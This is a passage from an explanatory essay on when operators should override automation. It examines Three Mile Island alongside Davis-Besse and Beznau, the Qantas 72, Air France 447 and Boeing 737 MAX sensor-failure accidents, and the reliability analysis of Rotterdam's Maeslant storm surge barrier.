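The alarms included several signs of an open valve, but the crew found innocent explanations for some and missed the meaning of others. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the pipe downstream of the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a slight leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F before the accident, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. At 4:11 an alarm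 signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Temperature and pressure in the building then rose quickly, and the crew turned on its fans and cooling equipment without asking where the heat came from.

Soon after 5 a.m. the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators followed their training and shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 to protect them from damage, which ended the forced flow through the core. Like the pipeline controllers at Marshall, the operators interpreted each new piece of evidence to fit the explanation they already had.

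One of the operators' interventions was sound. Pumps were moving water from the containment sump into a neighbouring building, and Frederick recommended stopping them because he did not know where the water was coming from and thought it might be radioactive. The water was slightly radioactive, and as much as 8,000 gallons may have been transferred before the crew stopped the pumps at 4:39. Automatic protection did not seal the containment building for nearly four hours.

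### Who found the open valve

The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, when the water was already below the top of the core. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it. In the usual account, this supervisor noticed the high temperature in the drain pipe, which the night crew had explained away. But Frederick also testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site, remembered asking about the block valve during a telephone conference shortly after 6 a.m. Someone went to check and reported that it was shut. The commission did not settle who deserved the credit, but in two of the three versions, the person who brought up the valve had not spent the night relying on the crew's explanation.

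Closing the valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water. The crew did not turn the injection pumps back up for almost another hour, and then kept the flow high for only 18 minutes. Later calculations suggest that by 6:48 as much as two thirds of the 12-foot core was uncovered and parts of it were at 3,500 to 4,000°F or more.

### What the automation would have done alone

In the first 100 minutes the primary loop lost some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, including water the operators drained deliberately. The injection pumps were supplying about 1,000 gallons a minute before Frederick cut them back, and less than 100 afterwards. The comparison is inexact, because the leak would have been larger if the pumps had kept the pressure up, but the margin is wide. The commission concluded that the accident would have remained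 a minor inconvenience for the utility if the operators had left the pumps on.

If the operators had left the automation on, the pumps would have kept the core covered, giving the crew hours to find the leak. This would not have ended the emergency. The pressurizer would have filled, as the operators feared, and water would have kept spilling through the stuck valve onto the floor of the containment building. The pumps' water supply was finite, so someone would eventually have had to close the block valve or arrange to recirculate the spilled water.

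### The same failure at Davis-Besse and Beznau

Eighteen months earlier, another crew had faced almost the same situation. On 24 September 1977, the new Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, also a Babcock & Wilcox design, lost feedwater to one steam generator. The NRC's event record, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, describes a relief valve that opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. A relay was missing from its control circuit. The water in the loop reached boiling point within six minutes, and the pressurizer level rose to its maximum. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to the NRC.

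The shift supervisor that night later wrote about both accidents in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014). He says plainly that his crew also shut off the injection pumps, for the same reason. Five licensed operators took part in the decision or went along with it. The first section's worked example used an assumed rate of one wrong override of the protection per hundred demands, but crews wrongly overrode it in both of these accidents at Babcock & Wilcox plants.

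The Davis-Besse crew then recovered. By Devanney's account, Derivan realised after about ten minutes that the reactor water was boiling and pushing up the level, but he did not know why. At 23 minutes he heard that pressure in the containment building was rising, which only a leak could explain, so he ordered the block valve closed. Even then the crew did not restart injection, because the level still read high.

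A similar event had occurred in 1974 in a Westinghouse reactor at Beznau in Switzerland. The operators there recognised the stuck valve in about three minutes. A reader commenting on Devanney's article, citing the NRC's inquiry into Three Mile Island, attributes this to a mechanical indicator in the control room that showed the valve's position.

| | Beznau, 1974 | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
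|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the valve's position | Mechanical indicator | No direct indication | Light showing the command |
| Time to recognise or isolate the leak | About 3 minutes | 20 to 25 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| What prompted the response | The indicator | Rising containment pressure | Disputed; possibly a newcomer's suggestion |
| Damage to the core | None reported | None | Severe |

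The three events involved different crews and plants, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one indicator. But the difference between three minutes and more than two hours is large, and the mechanism is obvious.

Davis-Besse was also lucky to be running at only 9% power after about half a year of operation, so its fuel gave off much less heat after shutdown. Bert Dunn, who headed emergency core cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in February 1978 that at full power the core would probably have been uncovered. Recognising the leak quickly would still have helped at Three Mile Island. Containment pressure was rising there by about 4:20, much as it had at Davis-Besse. If the crew had drawn the same conclusion as the Davis-Besse crew and closed the block valve at 4:25, it would have been shut more than an hour before the last circulation pump stopped and about an hour and a half before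 the first evidence of ruptured fuel.

The operators could also have known about the problem in advance. NRC records show that the relief valve at Three Mile Island had already stuck open on 29 March 1978, after an electrical fault. Devanney describes several warnings that were not acted on. Dunn's memo proposed new instructions for operators, but Babcock & Wilcox never sent them out. In 1977, an engineer at another utility worked out that a leak at the top of the pressurizer would raise the level while the pressure fell, and that this might lead operators to stop the pumps. The NRC filed his study. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, took his concerns about Davis-Besse to two of the agency's commissioners only days before the accident.

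### Operator error or misleading instruments

The commission found that falling pressure together with a constant temperature should have clearly alerted the crew to a loss of coolant. It also found that the crew's training had not prepared them for the accident and was partly responsible for making it worse. Derivan objects that the commission still listed operator error as a fundamental cause, while treating the manufacturer's failure to heed the earlier incident at Davis-Besse as only a contributing factor.

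Derivan's own explanation is that the operators' training failed to distinguish between two kinds of leak. Babcock & Wilcox taught a rule for controlling injection that was correct for a small leak in the water-filled part of the loop. The company did not understand how the plant would behave if the leak was in the steam space of the pressurizer, so it did not teach that case. A trainee who broke the rule would fail the company's certification exam. Derivan compares the crew to a driver who is rewarded in a simulator for steering the wrong way on ice and then blamed for the crash.

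The company's correspondence supports him. In November 1977 one of its engineers, Joe Kelly, questioned how the Davis-Besse crew had handled the injection pumps. His colleague Frank Walters replied within nine days that the crew had acted correctly given their training, and that he and the training department assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction. Walters made the same mistake as the operators even though he was not dealing with an emergency. Derivan also suspects that the investigators deliberately avoided blaming the manufacturer, partly because a lawsuit was coming. He offers no direct evidence of this, but his argument about the training does not depend on it.

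Other accounts blame the equipment more. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* names deficient control room instruments and inadequate emergency training as root causes. Goedicke and colleagues treat the accident as a failure of interface design and blame a philosophy that "sidelined human control". That description fits the displays but not the injection pumps, because the operators could override them too easily.

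Training explains the decision to cut back the pumps better than carelessness does, because about a dozen operators at two plants made or accepted the same choice. It explains the next two hours less well. Derivan, with the same training and a similarly uninformative panel, worked out that his reactor was boiling. The Three Mile Island crew did not reach the same conclusion, even with the drain pipe temperature, the flooded sump, the containment pressure and the shaking pumps as evidence.

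Who was to blame matters less for the choice between operators and automation than it did to the people involved. A crew that overrides protection because it was badly trained uncovers the core just as surely as a careless one. Replacing the operators would not have helped, since their replacements would have learned the same rule. The misunderstanding was a common-cause failure among people, with the training programme as the coupling factor. The automation avoided the error only because its designers had linked injection to pressure. If they had also programmed it to stop the pumps when the pressurizer was full, it would have made the same mistake sooner.

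### What changed afterwards

The NRC required plants to show the actual position of their relief valves, using a sensor on the valve or in the pipe downstream. Control rooms also gained a display that used temperature and pressure to show how far the reactor water was from boiling, which the crew had needed to know. Pressurised-water plants added instruments to detect an uncovered core, often by measuring the water level in the reactor vessel. Instruments can still give false readings, as the water-level gauges at Fukushima Daiichi did in 2011.

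Designers can still repeat the mistake of the panel light. Goedicke and colleagues propose switches and buttons that move by themselves to match the state of an automated system, so that operators can see or feel that state at the control. They have built early prototypes but have not yet established how well the idea works. At Three Mile Island, such a switch would have helped only if it had responded to a sensor on the valve. If it had responded to the command instead, it would have wrongly shown the valve as closed, as the light did.

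Training simulators also had to reproduce leaks like this one, including the misleading water level. Plants added a shift technical adviser, an engineer who helps the crew diagnose a problem without working the controls, much as the newcomers did that morning. After Davis-Besse also lost feedwater in 1985, NRC staff found that most plants had these advisers in the control room or immediately available.

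Under the older emergency procedures, operators had to identify the accident first and then follow the instructions for it. The new ones start from symptoms, such as water close to boiling or a steam generator running dry, so that a crew can protect the core before it knows what has broken. Crews still depend on instruments, as the false level readings in the Halden simulations showed decades later.

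Operators can still stop the injection pumps, because sometimes the pumps should be stopped, but a high pressurizer level is no longer enough reason to do so. The crew must first confirm that the water in the loop is well below its boiling point. Frederick's plant would have failed that check within about a minute of his cutting the flow.

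## Airliners with false sensor data: Qantas 72, Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The operators at Three Mile Island overrode automation that was responding correctly. Airline pilots have faced the opposite problem, in which flight computers acted on false data or disconnected because of it. Flight recorders store what the sensors measured and how the controls moved, so investigators can reconstruct these events second by second. Investigators can also compare how different crews responded, because the same fault has occurred on more than one flight, and in one case on the same aircraft on consecutive days.

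### How an airliner measures angle and speed

The angle of attack is the angle at which air meets the wing. A small vane on the side of the fuselage swings to line up with the airflow, and a sensor reads its position. If the angle is too large, air no longer flows smoothly over the wing, and the wing loses much of its lift. This is a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose. Airspeed is calculated from the difference between two pressures. A forward-facing tube, the pitot probe, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and openings in the fuselage measure the pressure of the surrounding air.

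The Airbus A330 has three air data units, each with its own vane and pitot probe. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas flight 72, the flight control computers used the median of the three values for most measurements, so a single wildly wrong value had no effect. Angle of attack was an exception because one vane is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, and taking the median would then discard the left vane's value, although it was the most accurate. Airbus therefore had the computers average the values from the left vane and one of the right-hand vanes, and use the third only as a check.

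Two timers protected this average. If any vane differed too much from the median for more than one second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. As soon as either averaged value strayed, the computers also used the last good average for the next 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of values without comparing them with the third vane. This was safe for a lasting error, because the one-second check would already have removed it, and for a single short spike, because it would have passed. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as real.

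### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board when one of its air data units began mixing false values with true ones. The unit was probably attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another, but the ATSB never established what triggered the fault. Two seconds after the fault began, the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded intermittently for the rest of the flight.

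Two minutes after the fault began, the angle-of-attack data spiked twice, 1.2 seconds apart. The true angle was 2.3 degrees and the second spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers calculated an average of about 26 degrees, which would have meant a stall. Two protective functions together moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to push the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the computers did not respond to it for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

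The crew could not identify the fault, but they worked out which instruments to trust. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by the steady ones. The warning screen gave little help, because new messages kept pushing the old ones down and none identified the faulty air data. The crew decided another dive was possible, kept everyone seated and diverted to Learmonth, where they landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

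The Qantas pilots could have prevented the dives only by switching off the faulty unit's air data within the first two minutes. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect this, since nothing indicated that the fault could affect the flight controls. The dives alone would probably not have destroyed the aircraft, because the protective functions could move the elevators only so far and had little or no effect near the ground. The aircraft still needed a pilot, because the second autopilot, which had good data and could have flown much of the route, would have disconnected at each dive. The captain's restraint also mattered, since pulling too hard would have thrown people about more violently. For two seconds he could not override the protection at all, the opposite of the problem at Three Mile Island, where the operators could override it too easily.

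The flaw dated from 1991–92, when Airbus changed the logic to solve a problem found in flight tests. Reviews, simulations and further tests did not reveal it. It caused a dive only once in 28 million flight hours, which was within the certification limit for an event of this severity. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose values keep jumping. The ATSB mentions that comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose to the horizon) could also have helped. Like the missing alarm for a flat water level at Taum Sauk, this check would have needed no new sensors.

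### Air France 447

Eight months later another A330, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic at night. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes. Having three probes did not help, because the same ice could block all of them. The computers detected that the readings were inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. Two copilots were at the controls, and the captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier.

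The timeline below comes from the 2012 final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The copilot flying takes control and raises the nose; the stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
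| 44 | The nose is down to about 6 degrees and the angle of attack is just under 5 degrees |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the copilot selects full thrust and raises the nose again |
| About 60 | All three speed displays agree |
| 97 | The captain returns; within seconds the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 130 | The copilot lowers the nose and the stall warning sounds again |
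| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The left-hand speed display on Air France 447 was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the copilots had kept the nose where it was and set normal cruising thrust, the aircraft would very probably have stayed near its altitude until the readings returned. Software could have followed the same simple rule, but the designers had the automation disconnect and leave the copilots, who had been monitoring a quiet flight, to handle the problem.

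Startle is the involuntary reaction to a sudden, unexpected event. It can cause abrupt movements and disrupt thinking for some seconds. The recordings fit this description. The copilot moved his sidestick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits, while raising the nose to 11 degrees. His colleague read out the warning messages in no clear order. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and the BEA thought the crew might never have registered the stall warning among the other sounds.

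Startle explains the next three and a half minutes less well. By then the copilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing, and some of the equipment reinforced their mistake. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared, then came back in a mode that directed a climb. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching it off, but neither copilot called for the procedure. The pilot flying also seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, and he may have believed that an A330 could not stall, which was true only in the normal control mode.

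The stall warning then became misleading. Once the aircraft was falling steeply with its nose up, the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A crew that did not already understand the situation could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

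### Three flights of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tended to push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. The aircraft had a vane on each side to measure the angle of attack, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. The accident summary *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* describes MCAS as undisclosed, so pilots had no reason to look for it.

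The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel that move the stabiliser electrically, but if the angle-of-attack reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Two cutout switches between the pilots stopped MCAS for good, but they also disabled the control-wheel switches, so the pilots had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

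Lion Air's engineers in Indonesia had been trying to fix faults in the speed and altitude displays of one 737 MAX since 26 October 2018. According to the Aviation Safety Network, they replaced an angle-of-attack sensor in Denpasar on 28 October. The replacement was faulty, and on the next two flights the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 |
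|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two vanes | About 20 degrees | About 20 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds, after the flaps retracted | 10 seconds, after the flaps retracted | 9 seconds, after the flaps retracted |
| Crew's response | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Countered two, the first only partly, then used the cutout switches |
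| State of the electric system at the end | Off | On | Apparently switched back on |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed, 189 killed | Crashed, 157 killed |

The two Lion Air flights are close to a controlled comparison because different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. On both flights, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft left the ground, and the left-hand speed and altitude readings disagreed with those on the right. The first crew noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and the captain used the cutout switches to stop it. He tested the diagnosis by switching the system back on, and when the problem returned almost at once, he switched it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

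The next day's crew responded to each movement but did not remove the cause. They nearly found a way out when they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, because MCAS did not work with the flaps out. When they retracted the flaps, the movements started again. The crew did not know about MCAS, so they had no obvious reason to connect the movements with the flaps.

The second crew also did not learn what the first had discovered. After the first crew landed safely, their captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. The NTSB's account of that conversation does not mention the nose-down movements, and the *B38M* summary calls the written defect entry incomplete. The aircraft took off again with the same fault.

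The Ethiopian pilots had more information than the Lion Air crew, because nine days after the Lion Air crash the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had expanded the 737 MAX procedure to describe the symptoms of a false angle reading and to say that the cutout switches must stay off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them, but before returning the stabiliser to a balanced position, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before the crash, the recorder shows two short electric movements to raise the nose, which could only have worked if the switches were on again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

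Investigators disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the pilots. Indonesia's final report blamed mechanical and design problems and inadequate pilot training, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). Ethiopia's report blamed MCAS alone. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* explains that the NTSB accepted that MCAS played a part but wanted Ethiopia's report to include the crew's management of the flight and the airline's preparation. The two agencies also disagreed about what went wrong with the sensor, though on either account one false reading was enough to start the sequence. Airways reports the NTSB's view that a bird could have struck the vane during take-off, and Flightradar24 quotes the NTSB's objection that Ethiopia's electrical explanation was "unsupported by evidence".

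### What Boeing assumed and what it changed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classified this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and take "immediate action". The FAA guidance quoted by the NTSB doesn't specify a number of seconds, although later inquiries widely cited four. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to counter the first movement about 12 seconds after it started.

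Boeing's pilots had tested the hazard in a simulator, but engineers produced it by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in a real aircraft. The test pilots therefore responded to one clear fault, without the shaking control column and the confusing speed and altitude warnings that the airline crews also faced. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect pilots' responses.

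The redesigned MCAS compares both vanes. An FAA official told Congress that it could not operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could act only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved" (Air101, 2019). The first rule alone would have kept MCAS inactive on all three flights, whatever the pilots did. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right, so the only safe response is for MCAS to stop operating. It can stop because pilots can fly without it. The A330's computers use the angle of attack throughout a normal flight, which is why the aircraft has three vanes.

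Comparing the vanes does not protect against a common-cause failure, which cold weather can produce. *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FAA proposed new vane heaters for 133 older US-registered 737s. Water can enter a vane's pivot on the ground and freeze before or during flight. The FAA acted after false stall warnings on MD-90s, which have related sensors. The older 737s do not have MCAS, so the main danger is an unreliable stall warning.

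### Why some crews recovered

Crews did best when they could quickly identify what to switch off. Three Qantas flights had the same type of air data fault. In September 2006, a crew noticed an intermittent warning light and took 30 minutes to switch off the faulty air data. Luckily, no pair of spikes caused a dive in that time. The crew of flight 72 had no such light before the dives and never switched off the faulty unit's air data. In December 2008, a third crew did so after 28 seconds. By then Airbus had issued a procedure that told pilots to switch off the air data whenever a particular fault message appeared, and Qantas had added it to simulator training. The third crew therefore did not have to diagnose the fault themselves.

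Crews with more height had more time to correct a problem, but that did not guarantee recovery. Qantas 72 could lose 690 feet from cruising altitude without danger of hitting the ground, while the 737 MAX pilots had to solve their problem soon after take-off. The Air France 447 crew had about 35,000 feet and more than four minutes, but the aircraft was stalled for most of the descent and they did not recognise it.

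An extra pilot helped when he arrived early enough or had a clear job. On Qantas 72, the first officer returned from his break after the second dive and took over the radio and contact with the airline's engineers, while the captain concentrated on flying. Press reports in 2019 credited an off-duty pilot in the cockpit with spotting the runaway stabiliser on the Lion Air flight that landed safely, though the NTSB's account does not mention him. The Air France captain also came to the problem fresh, like the newcomers at Three Mile Island, but the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had "tried everything", and the stall warning stopped soon after he came in.

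How pilots could disconnect the automation also mattered. The A330 had a simple button for switching off the faulty unit's air data, but pilots had to know to press it. On the 737 MAX, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser, which was their quickest way of correcting it. The Lion Air crew on 28 October managed without electric control. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned it back on while the aircraft was still out of balance. A separate switch for MCAS would have let pilots stop the false commands and keep electric control.

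Practice is harder to judge, because the reports do not measure each crew's skill. The Air France copilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but he was out of the cockpit when the readings failed. The BEA notes that after basic training a pilot may meet the start of a stall only a few times in a career. This is the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, in a crew whose aircraft would have prevented the stall in normal operation.

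## The Maeslant storm surge barrier: a flood defence built to run without people

In the late 1980s, the designers of the storm surge barrier that protects Rotterdam decided that computers would determine when to close it and then close it, with no human operator to take over. They expected people to make too many mistakes. A later study put the chance of a failed closure at about one in ten, a hundred times what the design allowed. The agency that runs the barrier now relies on staff to repair or bypass the automation during a storm if necessary, and includes this work in its reliability calculations.

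### How the barrier closes

The Maeslant barrier crosses the New Waterway, the shipping channel between the port of Rotterdam and the North Sea. It was the last part of the Delta Works, the system of dams, dikes and barriers that the Netherlands built after the sea flooded its south-west in 1953. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, explains that the alternative to a barrier was to strengthen the dikes through Rotterdam and Dordrecht, which would have taken decades and disrupted historic city centres. The barrier opened in 1997 and protects about two million people.

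The barrier has two hollow gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high. In normal weather they sit in docks on opposite banks and leave the channel completely open. A computer system called BOS, a Dutch abbreviation for "decision and support system", monitors weather forecasts, water levels and the state of the equipment. It starts a closure when it predicts a water level more than 3 metres above normal sea level at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht.

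BOS also sets the closing time according to the flow of the Rhine. If the river is carrying less than 6,000 cubic metres a second, the gates close once the sea has risen 2 metres above normal. If it is carrying more, they close earlier, when the tide turns at low water, to leave room behind the barrier for river water to collect.

A second computer system then runs the machinery. The dock doors open, and a motor unit on top of each gate drives it out into the channel while valves and pumps adjust the water in its 13 compartments to keep the gate balanced. Once the gates are in position, the compartments fill and the gates sink onto a sill on the riverbed, which takes up to two hours. They rest there only lightly, so they can rise quickly if something unexpected happens. After the storm, the pumps empty the compartments and the gates float back to their docks. In a long storm, the gates may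 have to rise to let river water out and then sink again.

Few of these steps happen by themselves if the power or the software fails. The oldest Dutch storm surge barrier, on the Hollandsche IJssel river, has gates that hang above the water and can close by gravity without outside power. The Maeslant barrier has no equivalent fail-safe state, because the city can flood from the sea if the barrier stays open or from the river if it stays closed too long.

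### Why the designers left people out

The design allowed at most one failed closure in 1,000. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a Delft dissertation that uses the barrier as its main case, reports that this limit led the contractor to choose fully automatic closure, to avoid failures from human error.

The designers chose automation because people are not reliable enough. A closure has many essential steps, and their failure probabilities add up, so each must be far below 1 in 1,000. *Failure Analysis of the Hydraulic Drive System in a Storm Surge Barrier* (2001) gives the requirement for the hydraulic drive and control system as less than one failure in a million operations. The human error probabilities that Waasdorp takes from a US nuclear handbook run from 0.001, for a highly trained operator detecting a simple signal, to 0.6, for an untrained one diagnosing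 a complex fault. Even at 0.001, a single essential human step would have used up the whole failure probability allowed for a closure.

The designers then had to give the software the reliability that human operators lacked. The programmers of BOS used formal methods, specifying parts of the system in mathematical notation to check for contradictions before writing the code. This helps show that a program meets its specification, but it cannot show that the specification covers every situation a storm might produce.

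### The reassessment of 2003

Soon after the barrier opened, experts at Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that manages the main roads, waterways and flood defences, argued that it did not meet the requirement. In 2000 the agency decided to redo the reliability analysis. The nuclear consultancy NRG finished the work in 2003 and estimated that about one closure in ten would fail. No storm had yet required the barrier to close.

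Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the difference. The first is that the designers made a single estimate of the chance that the software would fail, whereas NRG made a separate estimate for each task the software performed. The lowest value NRG could assign to one task was higher than the designers' estimate for all the software.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If the software must complete 20 tasks and each fails once in 1,000 closures, the chance that at least one fails is

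1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02,

or 20 times the allowance for the whole barrier. The calculation assumes that the tasks fail independently, and if they shared the same faults the total would be lower. Software estimates are also much less certain than estimates for pumps, because a program does not wear out at a steady rate that technicians can measure. NRG's figure therefore showed that nobody had good grounds for believing in 1 in 1,000. It was weaker evidence that the true figure was 1 in 10.

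The second reason was that Rijkswaterstaat had not set up the high-standard safety organisation that the designers had assumed would run the barrier. This undermined many of the other failure probabilities, which are valid only if people test, maintain and repair the equipment properly. The barrier therefore still depended on people between closures, even though the designers had removed operators from the closing procedure.

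Maintenance errors of this kind have happened. In *Maeslant Barrier*, a Rijkswaterstaat presentation, Walraven (2019) cites a case in which someone had tightened all the bolts too hard, as an example of human error that is difficult to model. It is also a potential common-cause failure, since the same mistake weakens every bolt. Waasdorp describes a water pump that nobody had tested after maintenance. Nobody discovered the fault until the barrier needed the pump.

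### A looser limit

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could improve the barrier but could not reach 1 in 1,000. It therefore studied how a limit of 1 in 100 would affect the dikes inland. A 2006 analysis found that the change would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike. The agency adopted the looser limit, which is now a legal requirement.

The decision was reasonable, because higher dikes can give residents some protection from floods when the barrier fails. But it left the barrier as the weakest part of the system. Mooyaart calculated that more than 70% of expected floods in Rotterdam would happen because the barrier had not closed. The rest would come from storms that break the barrier or bring too much water even when it is closed.

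To meet the new limit, Rijkswaterstaat reorganised its maintenance around the risk analysis. Staff compare the barrier's calculated reliability with the legal limit and plan tests, repairs and replacements accordingly. *Asset management for storm surge barriers* (Kharoubi, van den Boomen and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach, which the agency now uses for its other storm surge barriers too.

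Walraven gives each of the barrier's 60 pumps a probability of 8.6 in a million of failing when called on, and 3 in a million of failing in each hour of an eight-hour run. Together these come to about 33 in a million per pump for each closure, so the chance that at least one pump fails is about 0.002, or one closure in 500. The barrier can tolerate some of these failures because it has spare capacity. The figures also depend on staff testing the pumps every month, inspecting them every year and repairing faults within 48 hours.

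### Counting human recovery

The other main change was to officially count staff's ability to recover from failures as part of the barrier's reliability. Rijkswaterstaat wrote procedures for repairing or working around failures during a closure, and estimated how often staff would carry them out successfully. The barrier still closes automatically, but according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, an operational team is always on hand when the agency expects flooding, to watch the process and intervene manually if necessary.

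Staff can take over from the computers as well as repair the machinery. In EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), Harold van Waveren, a senior flood safety adviser at Rijkswaterstaat, identifies the software as the greatest risk, but adds that staff can ignore it and make sure by hand that the barrier closes. The agency has also added another way to control the ballast system, which fills and empties the gates, and keeps spare parts on site.

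The calculation starts with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failed closure back through all the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The barrier's tree has about 9,000 basic events and takes roughly 1,600 pages to print. Software finds the smallest combinations of events that are enough to stop a closure, such as a broken motor together with a broken spare. For each combination, analysts check whether staff have a suitable procedure for correcting it. If they do, the analysts multiply its probability by the probability that staff will fail to correct it. A separate program, OPSCHEP, supplies these human error probabilities from the same US nuclear handbook.

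Waasdorp reports that the fault tree alone, which leaves out recovery actions by staff, gives a failure probability of about 0.07, or seven closures in 100. To meet the legal limit of 0.01, staff would have to prevent about six of every seven of these failures.

This target is demanding but not absurd. If staff could attempt a recovery from every failure and succeeded nine times in ten, the total probability of failure would be 0.007, just within the limit. But some failures may have no workable recovery. If these made up a fifth of the original total, a share assumed here for illustration, they would contribute 0.014 on their own, and the barrier would miss the limit however well the staff performed.

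| Figure | Chance of a failed closure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Design limit | 1 in 1,000 | Fully automatic closure |
| NRG's estimate, 2003 | About 1 in 10 | Before human recovery was formalised |
| Current legal limit | 1 in 100 | Staff may repair or bypass equipment |
| Fault tree alone, reported in 2025 | About 7 in 100 | No recovery by staff |
| Waasdorp's training scenarios | 0.4, 1 and 9 in 100 | High, normal and low training, scaled to the legal limit |

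Waasdorp used the training scenarios to estimate how much the result depends on the staff. They assume that the barrier exactly meets the limit of 0.01 with normally trained staff, and vary the staff's error probabilities using the nuclear handbook. The median result was 0.004 with highly trained staff and 0.09 with poorly trained staff. Failed recovery alone cannot explain the 0.09, because the fault tree gives only 0.07 when nobody attempts any recovery. Poorly trained staff would have to cause extra failures to reach 0.09, and the scenarios do not model such failures. The results support the more modest conclusion that training could make the difference between meeting the limit and missing it.

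Nobody has checked the human reliability figures against how the barrier's own staff perform. Experts who spoke to Waasdorp also doubted whether the figures take enough account of stress, time pressure and the complexity of the work. The Halden experiments showed that such estimates can differ widely even for a well-documented control room, and there is much less experience with the barrier to draw on.

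### What the analysis may leave out

The barrier's managers still have trouble meeting even the looser limit. In 2022, a statutory assessment by Rijkswaterstaat concluded that nobody could independently verify the reliability analysis, because its assumptions, data and methods were not clear enough. Mooyaart adds that the agency's reliability experts believe the analysis misses important ways the barrier could fail. He found inconsistencies between the fault tree and the report that describes it, and considers the model difficult, perhaps impossible, to adapt.

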